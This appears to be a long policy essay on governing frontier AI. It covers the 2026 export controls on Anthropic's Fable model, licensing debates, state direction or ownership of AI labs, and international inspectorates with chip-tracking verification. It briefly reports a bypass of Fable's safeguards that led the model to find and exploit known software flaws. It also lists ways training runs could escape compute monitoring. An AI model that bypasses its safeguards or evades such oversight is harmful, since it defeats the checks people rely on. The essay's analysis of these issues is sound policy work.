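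The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence to export something. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and the department had already used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions the department cited. One concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for an order about all foreigners. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

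A harder legal question is whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user gets answers but never receives the model's parameters. The department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still found the legal framework plausible, partly because a model's answers might themselves contain controlled technical information. Harvard Law Review's essay expressed more doubt. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

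The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein summarizes, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the bypass had led Fable to identify a few minor, apparently simple software flaws, all already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports that every other model the company tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

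Anthropic's account is more detailed, though it comes from a company defending its product. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global, when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers may not have shared its alarm, although strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness.

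On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government more early access to future models, help from its staff with testing, and compute. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

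Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) notes that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had called the June order "voluntary in form", but after the Fable episode, a developer might reasonably wonder what would happen if it declined to take part.

### Why both sides cite it

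Supporters of licensing concluded from the episode that the government will block models anyway, so it should do so under clear rules. On the day it switched its models off, Anthropic said it supported a power to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein thought Congress would have to set the standards and the procedure.

Opponents saw the order as an abuse of the kind of power that licensing would give officials. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Adam Thierer, the defender of private control, who called the order a significant escalation in "the politicization of AI". There were grounds for suspicion, since the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, celebrated the order. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other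 models with similar abilities. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, had less sympathy for Anthropic and blamed Amodei's own "fear mongering" for what had happened.

Foreign users had a separate complaint, because they had no part in the decision that cut off their access. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". The EU's new powers would not have helped, because they let the Commission take a model off the market but not keep one available.

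Whether the episode counts against licensing depends on how well a statute would have restrained the same officials. Anthropic has since drafted one and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

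The department would have lost such a case if Anthropic was right about the bypass, but if Sacks was right, a usable cyber weapon might have stayed online while the judge considered the case. Anthropic's June framework suggested temporary emergency blocks that would lapse unless a court upheld them, which seems sensible. But the bill's high threshold also suits Anthropic, which had just had two models shut down on much weaker grounds. Amodei's essay listed automated AI research among the four risks that could justify a block, but the bill leaves it out.

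### Entrenchment and delay

Sacks objects that compliance costs favour large developers. If testing and reporting cost each developer $50 million a year, for example, one with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10%.

Amodei and Hassabis both reply by exempting smaller developers, but they use different criteria. Anthropic's framework exempts any developer below its financial thresholds, even one with a dangerous model. Hassabis would base the exemption on the model's abilities, so a start-up that reached the frontier would face a full review however little money it had. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Probably no threshold would exempt every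 small developer and still cover every dangerous model.

Large companies can also gain from what the rules contain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the more demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Leading developers can follow such rules easily, though the rules probably don't keep many rivals out either. Hassabis's plan could weaken competition more directly, because his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers, though that might also make AI safer.

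The other common objection is that review takes too long. The White House first planned a 90-day window and cut it to 30 days after worries about competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. A 30-day delay would use up about a quarter of that lead, and a 90-day delay about three quarters.

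Government testing delays a release less if it happens while the developer is still doing its own checks. American and British government testers examined Fable this way in the weeks before its launch. They still missed a bypass that caused trouble three days after release, so a regulator would also need powers after release. Those powers would do little about an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

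Tests and rules also go out of date. Amodei concedes that under a rigid list of requirements, 95% of the effort could easily go to things that turn out to matter little. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, which is far easier to change than a law. He would therefore confine the law to a few severe risks. Hassabis would have his standards body update its tests, perhaps every three months.

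In his essay, Amodei complains that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulators, and fears that a flood of AI-designed drugs will overwhelm the system. An AI regulator could become slow too, because the public is more likely to blame officials for a disaster they allowed than for a useful model they delayed.

So far Congress has been the slowest part of the process. Two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and in late November they were still rewriting its clause on state laws to preserve the stronger ones. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, found that none of the federal proposals for mandatory audits or testing had become law. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while a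 Republican holds the White House.

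## The case for state ownership or direction

Even if a regulator can block a release, a private company still guards the model, decides what to build next and keeps the profits. Some people who want a larger role for the state think no company can keep a decisive military technology away from foreign spies. Others think elected governments should choose what gets built, and still others think everyone should share the returns. Campaigners often treat these arguments as one, but the first points towards a secret national project, the second towards an open public laboratory and the third towards an investment fund.

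### A secret project or a public laboratory

The security argument became widely known through *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He expected AI to be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. Automated researchers would then speed up progress so much that whoever was ahead might gain an overwhelming military advantage. But a model's parameters are just a large file, and a spy who copied it would benefit from everything the developer had spent on training.

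Aschenbrenner thought the leading AI companies had about as much security as an ordinary start-up. He believed only a government could organize the isolated data centres, vetted staff and work in secure rooms needed to keep out a determined foreign state. He also wanted the United States to be far enough ahead that it could take some months to make its models safe without losing its lead. He predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, probably a joint venture in which the companies would work rather like defence contractors.

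Even the best-known argument for a national project supports state direction of the work more than state ownership. Lockheed Martin, for example, has private shareholders but builds secret aircraft under government security rules. The argument also depends on why the developers of open-weight models are so close behind. Tighter security would lengthen the lead if they rely on leaked secrets, but would do much less if they make the same discoveries independently.

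Security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders want to turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies. In an essay on Schneier on Security, they point out that the founders of both firms feared what companies such as Google would do with AI, and then came under the same commercial pressures. Under their proposal, Congress would oversee the research, the models would be open to inspection and free of advertising, and the agencies would have to justify the cost of training runs to the public.

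However, they propose this only if the companies fail in the financial markets. The state could then buy them cheaply and would owe the investors no reward. Such a failure looked unlikely after Anthropic's successful listing in November 2026.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls control of AI a question of sovereignty and wants the state to take the companies without paying for them or waiting for a collapse. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and finds it indefensible that people with such beliefs keep building it. This is a strong reason to take the decision away from the companies, but a weaker reason to expect a government to decide better, since a government that feared falling behind China might keep building it too.

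### Who would get the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders argues that the public should share in the wealth AI creates because AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity. He makes this argument in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office's 18 June announcement of the bill. The sovereign wealth fund would be a state-owned investment fund like Alaska's, which paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025.

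Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, any company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related receipts would pay a one-time tax of 50% of its equity, according to the bill's official summary. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) explains that the companies would issue new shares to pay it. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million for the fund, halving every existing owner's stake. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI work. By Reason's reading, the bill's definition is broad enough to include Tesla, Nvidia and Dell.

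Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would cost $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per American. (Reason's headline mistakenly says per month.) But most frontier developers are losing money, so their shares may pay little or nothing in dividends. If the fund had to sell 5% of its shares every year to cover the payments, its stake in each company would fall from half to about 30% within ten years.

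Unlike the other plans to share AI wealth, this one also transfers control. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and send representatives to each company's board. With half the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass anything. The tax would apply proportionally to all of a company's equity, and Reason reports that it would override company charters. It would therefore seem to cover the special share through which Anthropic's founders hold their majority.

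The commission's duties could conflict. The bill requires it to promote both public safety and the fund's solvency, along with worker welfare, fair competition and the environment. Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, but many might vote against doing so if they came to rely on an annual payment from AI companies.

OpenAI's own proposals are much smaller. In April 2026 it proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested giving the government 5% of OpenAI, with rivals such as Anthropic, Google and Meta giving similar stakes. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, valued OpenAI's share at about $42.6 billion. Free Press Journal's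 *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes the donated shares as the wealth fund's starting capital. At Sanders's payout rate, OpenAI's contribution would provide each American with about $6 a year.

| Proposal | Size | Voting power | Who benefits | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of every large AI company, about $7 trillion | Half the votes, with board seats to match | Every American, through payments and public services | Not law |
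| OpenAI's reported stake | Up to 5% of OpenAI, with similar stakes from rivals | No special powers reported | The public, through a government fund | No transfer reported |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not fixed | Not specified | Every citizen | Still a proposal |
| Anthropic's benefit fund | 5% of Anthropic | The company owns the fund | Non-profits, or groups of people the fund selects | Pledged in October, with its governance still to be settled |
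| Elon Musk's pledge | One SpaceX share per American child, about $11 billion | Negligible for any one child | Children | Promised for 2027 |

Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders could reintroduce it if Democrats win control, but he would still face a Republican president.

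President Trump likes the idea of public stakes in AI companies and said in the summer that they would make Americans partners in the technology. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for such stakes. The Trump administration holds stakes in 41 businesses, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, but its examples include no frontier developer. On 23 November Trump said he would have "loved" a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, but worried about insider-trading law.

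The two company pledges leave even the choice of beneficiaries in private hands. L.A. Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic's fund will be a company-owned corporation rather than a conventional charity. This structure gives the fund more freedom in how it spends the money, but it gives the public no claim to that money.

### Soft nationalization, lever by lever

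A government can gain control without owning shares. By early 2026, Anthropic had put its models into classified government systems on the condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted those limits removed and threatened to use the Defense Production Act. It then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

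*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, an anonymous former employee of a frontier developer, describes six kinds of pressure a government could use after such a refusal. A government could also demand information, which is usually the first step.

- Officials can demand information. An order by President Biden in 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump revoked it, but today's voluntary reviews give officials some of the same knowledge.
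- They can offer money, through advance contracts, loan guarantees or protection from lawsuits. This is quick, but money alone rarely puts a company at the frontier, and the audits that come with it slow the work down.
- They can steer chips, electricity and building permits towards cooperative companies, or take over a data centre. New chips can take years to arrive, while a company that is ready to use an existing data centre could start within weeks.
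- They can order a developer to share its parameters, data or training methods. Rivals may struggle to use methods designed for a different kind of model.
- They can influence where people work. Many researchers depend on visas, and officials could process them faster for favoured companies or restrict some projects to staff with security clearance.
- They can use rules against one company, as the Commerce Department did when its export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable. That can hold a company back but cannot make its competitors any better.
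- They can seek seats on the board, most easily in return for a bailout, and then replace the chief executive.

A board majority comes closest to ownership because it would give the state residual control. The other levers mostly affect one decision at a time, although a company that depends on the government for electricity, chips and contracts may start to anticipate what officials want.

The Cairo Review predicts that the leading developers will come to resemble the defence industry, with private owners, classified projects and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis. It lists four events that could speed this up: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization" as a response to superintelligence,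 meaning AI far more capable than any human.

### What US law allows

If these measures failed, officials would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act. Congress has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically. Title I lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets the government expand production with loans, purchases and guarantees. Title VII includes the power to demand information from industry.

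The government could probably use Title I to get priority access to a model that Anthropic already sells. Making Anthropic train a new version that no longer refuses certain military tasks would be harder to justify. As jhallard notes, it is unclear whether the Act can force a company to make a new product, even a simple one such as a mask. Some commentators also think that forcing a developer to change its model's responses raises constitutional problems.

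Ackerman wants to use the Act to confiscate the companies, but it gives the president no clear power to do that. The original version allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president acting alone would also face a Supreme Court precedent from 1952, when President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike and the Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

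Congress could authorize a takeover through eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which courts normally base on market value. At its November listing price, Anthropic alone would cost about a fifth of annual federal spending. Sanders's bill avoids this cost by labeling the transfer a tax, which requires no compensation. Shareholders would almost certainly sue, arguing that taking half a company is confiscation even if the law labels it a tax.

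A takeover would be far cheaper after a crash. In 2008 the US government took control of the failing mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, under a law Congress had passed weeks earlier. It also received the right to buy 79.9% of their ordinary shares for almost nothing. Schneier and Sanders's plan would probably work similarly, but it gives the public no control while the companies are doing well, which is when they are building the most powerful models.

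### How China directs companies it does not own

The Chinese state does much more to steer AI than register models. According to The Cairo Review, it also runs cybersecurity reviews, sets data rules and buys a great deal of AI. The body that supervises its largest state-owned companies is pushing them to invest in computing power and support open-source work. The current five-year plan adds public purchasing and leasing of computing power, and national systems for evaluating models. A private developer that depends on the state for approvals, sales and computing power has good reason to follow official priorities.

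Formal ownership could damage what the state wants from these companies. China's best developers rely on young engineers, commercial customers and research links abroad, and a company that answered mainly to officials might fall behind even if the state gave it plenty of compute. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing might still go further if a company resisted its guidance, a model caused serious harm, or a war over Taiwan broke out. Beijing would also be alarmed if an American developer crossed a dangerous threshold first. Its first steps would probably be tighter licensing, compulsory access for officials and limits on foreign users.

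The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry. Anthropic, a private American company, has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. On this evidence, strong state direction has not yet drawn Chinese AI companies far into military work, and private ownership does not prevent such work.

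China's example suggests that a state can direct an industry without buying it. But its methods depend on a ruling party with few legal limits, whereas an American company can challenge an order in court. China risks gradually stifling its companies. American officials are more likely to leave companies alone until a crisis and then improvise, much as they did with Fable.

### Whether the researchers would stay

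A government that seizes a data centre cannot make the developer's researchers work hard or write down everything they know. According to jhallard, much of the knowledge that keeps a developer at the frontier is unwritten, such as which experiments to trust, why a training run failed and who can fix a fragile system. Meta hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but jhallard judged in early 2026 that it had still not caught up with the leaders.

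The essay describes a scenario in which the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. Anthropic complies, but the work takes twice as long as usual because people stop staying late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. Three or four senior researchers leave, and the company has to reorganize without them. Investors become nervous, so the company struggles to pay for the compute it has promised to buy. The government guarantees the debts in return for board seats and more classified work, which slows everything further, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

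This thought experiment assumes that only one company comes under pressure while its rivals keep hiring. A government that took over every frontier developer would leave researchers with fewer places to go, though some could move abroad or retire, since many are already rich. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much power they have when another employer is ready to hire them. It is harder to know whether they would have resisted a government, because some might have seen working for it as a duty.

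The state could also pay staff properly. Schneier and Sanders would match salaries to those of the civil service, which seems a mistake if the aim is to stay at the frontier. They want to copy the national laboratories, but contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's laboratories, and the staff there are not on civil-service pay scales.

Automation may weaken the objection more than any pay rise would. Developers are trying to automate as much of their research as possible. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can collapse under pressure, while one with 15 executives overseeing automated research is more like an ordinary defence contractor. jhallard therefore suggests that the government might do best to wait. But Aschenbrenner thinks automated research would make the technology decisive, and he wants the security in place before that research is automated.

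### Whether rivals would allow it

A national project could also make war more likely. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence, that whoever builds it first would gain a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. China can see this advantage too, so if it is losing, it has a strong motive to attack before the race is over. Racing also leaves both sides less time to make sure they can control what they are building. And if the American government wins, it may become too powerful for Congress, the courts or voters to restrain.

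In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how a rival might attack an AI project. The rival could start by spying, then use cyberattacks to quietly ruin training runs, and finally bomb data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A huge secret project in the desert would be hard to hide and easy to attack. They still want the United States to compete, for example by making more of its own chips, but not through an open bid for control of superintelligence.

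Supporters of a national project can reply that a private superintelligence would frighten Beijing too. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already take the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that the American state takes precedence over its companies. American analysts often assume the same about China. If each government already thinks the other controls its developers, an official project might provoke a rival only slightly more than a private one would, and it would at least be better guarded.

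That is probably too optimistic. Beijing can still hope that an American company's customers, shareholders and foreign staff will limit what it does for the military. An official project would remove much of that hope, especially if its founders announced that they wanted a decisive lead.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China should agree not to race, because both would be better off if neither did. State control might make such an agreement easier to reach. The White House could promise that a project it ran would stop at a certain level of capability, whereas today it would first need the legal power to stop several private companies. China would still want to check that the project had stopped, and secrecy would make that harder.

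## The case for an international body

Supporters of an international body start from two problems with an agreement between the United States and China not to race. Both sides would need someone they trusted to check that each was complying, and the agreement would affect many countries that had no part in making it.

Harm from AI can easily cross borders, as it did in July when OpenAI's models reached government systems in Australia and Canada. A national regulator may give harm abroad too little weight. In the earlier example, a model worth $2 billion carried an expected $5 billion of damage. If four-fifths of that damage fell abroad, the developer's country would bear only $1 billion of it. A regulator that counted only domestic gains and losses would approve the release, provided most of the customers lived in that country.

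A government that takes the danger seriously may still not want to act alone, because slowing its own developers would shrink its lead and do nothing about developers elsewhere. President Trump reasoned this way after meeting Xi Jinping in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that others wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". A limit on every country at once would remove much of this worry if they all kept to it.

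People abroad also cannot vote in the country that decides how a technology is used. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

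These arguments support different kinds of international body. A deal among the few countries with frontier developers could reduce the danger and the rivalry, but it would give countries such as Kenya and Brazil no more say than they have now. A body with a seat for every country would give them a say, but it could do little about the danger unless the United States and China obeyed it.

### Four designs

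An inspectorate would leave the building of AI to companies and states but check that they followed agreed rules. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Altman has supported a similar body for AI since 2023. At a summit in February 2026, he said the world might need "something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to changes in the technology, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

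A joint laboratory would do the research itself. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its member countries share equipment that few of them could afford alone. A similar laboratory for AI could give scientists from many countries access to a frontier model, but it would have no power over private developers and would probably struggle to match their spending.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international laboratory called the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. That would end the race to build such AI, but whoever controlled MAGIC would control the most powerful technology in the world, and there would be no rival to turn to if it made a mistake.

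A jointly owned enterprise would divide power by investment. Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave its members votes in proportion to their shares. The United States started with about 61%, so it could block any proposal, but it could not pass important ones alone because they also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5%. Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill suggested in 2025 that an international AI project could copy this arrangement. A leading country might accept it because it would keep most of the votes, while its partners would get some influence and a share of the returns. If shares followed today's computing power, however, the United States would have three-quarters of the votes, and its partners' influence would depend almost entirely on the requirement for other members' support.

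The fourth design is a treaty to halt dangerous AI development. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguish the halt from an "Off Switch", their term for the laws, institutions and technical means that would make a halt possible. They think even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want the Off Switch, because governments could also use it against terrorism or in a crisis. They want a halt to follow and last until researchers can justify resuming development, which might take decades. They concede that this is not a complete strategy and that it would delay AI's benefits.

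MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a type of AI chip introduced in 2022.

| Design | What the body would control | What others would keep | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
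| Inspectorate | Standards and checks, perhaps with release authority over the most capable models | Ownership, development and returns | A country can refuse inspectors or hide its work |
| Joint laboratory (CERN) | Its own research and models | The freedom to compete with it | Companies can outspend it |
| Exclusive laboratory (MAGIC) | All five control rights over the most advanced AI | AI below an agreed level | Nobody outside can correct its mistakes |
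| Jointly owned enterprise (Intelsat) | Its own models and returns, with votes by investment | Rival projects, unless members agree to give them up | The largest investor dominates |
| Halt treaty | Permission to train above a limit | Everything below the limit | Secret training, and pressure to restart |

### How the pieces could fit together

Some of these designs could support one another. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a sequence that starts with national rules and might take decades to complete:

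1. Each government makes developers report a frontier training run in advance and assess its risks. Large data centres report how companies use their chips. Later, a developer might need permission both to train a model and to release it.
2. An International AI Agency brings these national rules into line and monitors whether countries apply them. It also promotes research and helps to share the benefits.
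3. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, allows only countries with rules certified by the agency to import the most advanced chips.
4. The United States, its allies and their companies carry out the largest training runs together at heavily guarded sites. They begin with a pilot project, gradually absorb the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries.

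Access to chips is the main reward for taking part. A country that refused inspections could still use AI, but would find it hard to train a frontier model. Belfield thinks such a system is feasible partly because many steps of the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers.

This reward matters less to a country that makes its own chips. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own industry. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, there is still time to offer China access in return for inspections. But three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on chips, including those that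 Chinese companies rent in other countries. A chip agreement will be worth less to China the longer it has to manage without American chips.

The order of the steps could also cause trouble. Belfield argues that an allied project would be more legitimate and less threatening than a purely American one, which is probably true for the allies. But Beijing might see an American-led group that restricted chips and then combined its training runs as a larger version of the national project it would already have reason to sabotage. Bringing China into the inspectorate before the allied project started seems safer, although the United States would then have to accept inspections too.

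### What inspectors could check

Frontier AI training is hard to hide completely. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Inspectors could find a site like that from its power lines and cooling equipment, and officials could compare its electricity use with what its owner had declared.

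A data centre's electricity bill can show that it is busy, but not whether it is training a new model or answering millions of customers' questions, so inspectors would need to know more about the chips. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording every change of owner, and auditing some chips at random. An inspector could also send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would fail to answer in time. The test would not reveal the owner's data or methods. Site visits could then confirm that the reports were accurate and that nobody had tampered with the chips.

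Some of the records a treaty would need may come from trade policy. Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the summer. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department has offered funding for a system to record where chips come from and speed them through customs, starting in Panama.

A treaty with a lower compute limit would depend more on tracking chips. By a rough calculation, about 320 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in three months while drawing about half a megawatt, which is far too little to stand out. Sixteen H100s would take about five years, so 16 chips is a sensible threshold for monitoring, but inspectors would have to track a very large number of small installations.

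Several other things would escape these checks:

- Better methods reduce the compute a model needs. If they halved it every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, which is below the EU's threshold. The treaty would have to keep lowering its limit or restrict research, and checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips.
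- A developer could split a training run across many small sites. Belfield admits that advances in this kind of training would weaken his plan.
- Chips bought before the registry began, smuggled past it or made in secret would be missing from the records.
- Open-weight models already released would stay in circulation, though inspectors could limit the compute people use to run or retrain them.
- A count of chips would not show how carefully a company tests its models. The Hugging Face break-in came from an evaluation, so an inspectorate that looked only for illegal training would probably have missed it.

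These gaps matter more for a permanent halt than for a shorter slowdown. Monitoring under a treaty could probably detect the largest training runs for some years, as long as frontier models still need enormous data centres. The treaty would be less able to stop a determined state from slowly catching up with banned models once methods improved.

Countries must also agree on who does the checking. American and Chinese companies would not want each other's engineers in their data centres, since an inspector might learn trade or military secrets. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) suggests that technologically advanced middle powers could mediate and certify compliance when the great powers cannot verify each other's claims. South Korea, one of the countries it compares, is an American ally, so China might not accept it as neutral.

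### The state of diplomacy in December 2026

The United Nations has the widest membership. At its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, all 193 member states could take part alongside companies, academics and campaign groups. A scientific panel of 40 members, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report there. The panel chose not to make policy recommendations because its leaders thought recommendations would politicize the evidence.

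The UN still has no authority over AI training runs. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, the only further session the General Assembly has approved so far. In the consultations before Geneva, governments gave top priority to help with building their own AI skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments therefore seem more interested in getting a larger share of AI than in limiting it.

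China's new organization offers them some of that help. In July, twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, outside the UN system. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among them. The day after the signing, Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. At a discussion organized by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, some participants called WAICO an "optics exercise" without clear commitments. That criticism may be harsh for a body only a few days old, but WAICO's published aims concern cooperation and development, and nothing in them suggests that its officials could inspect a Chinese developer.

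Sam Altman has proposed an international AI forum led by the United States. He raised the idea with G7 leaders in June and set it out in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a forum of governments, independent experts and others that would set standards, assess risks and oversee developers. Countries that followed the rules would get stable access to the most advanced models, according to the Portuguese outlet ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para "tornar a IA segura para todos"* (2026).

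The Fable episode had just shown foreign users why stable access mattered, and many Pax Silica members have asked for reassurance that they will have it. But only the American government could give that reassurance, because it would still have the export powers it used in June. OpenAI would also gain customers in countries that accepted the bargain. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that the G7 accept the companies' offer of common standards, but involve governments and civil society in writing them and make them binding. Altman's idea has not yet led to a working forum. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in late September OpenAI was still asking Washington to lead such a coalition.

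Talks between the United States and China matter most because the leading developers are in these two countries. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a separate dialogue on AI. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Bessent listed three subjects on 10 November: testing advanced models before release, keeping AI under human control, and reporting serious incidents directly. He did not say whether the channel was working yet.

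When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this in a television interview the next day. The written statements released after the talks did not mention it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control. By the end of the month, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

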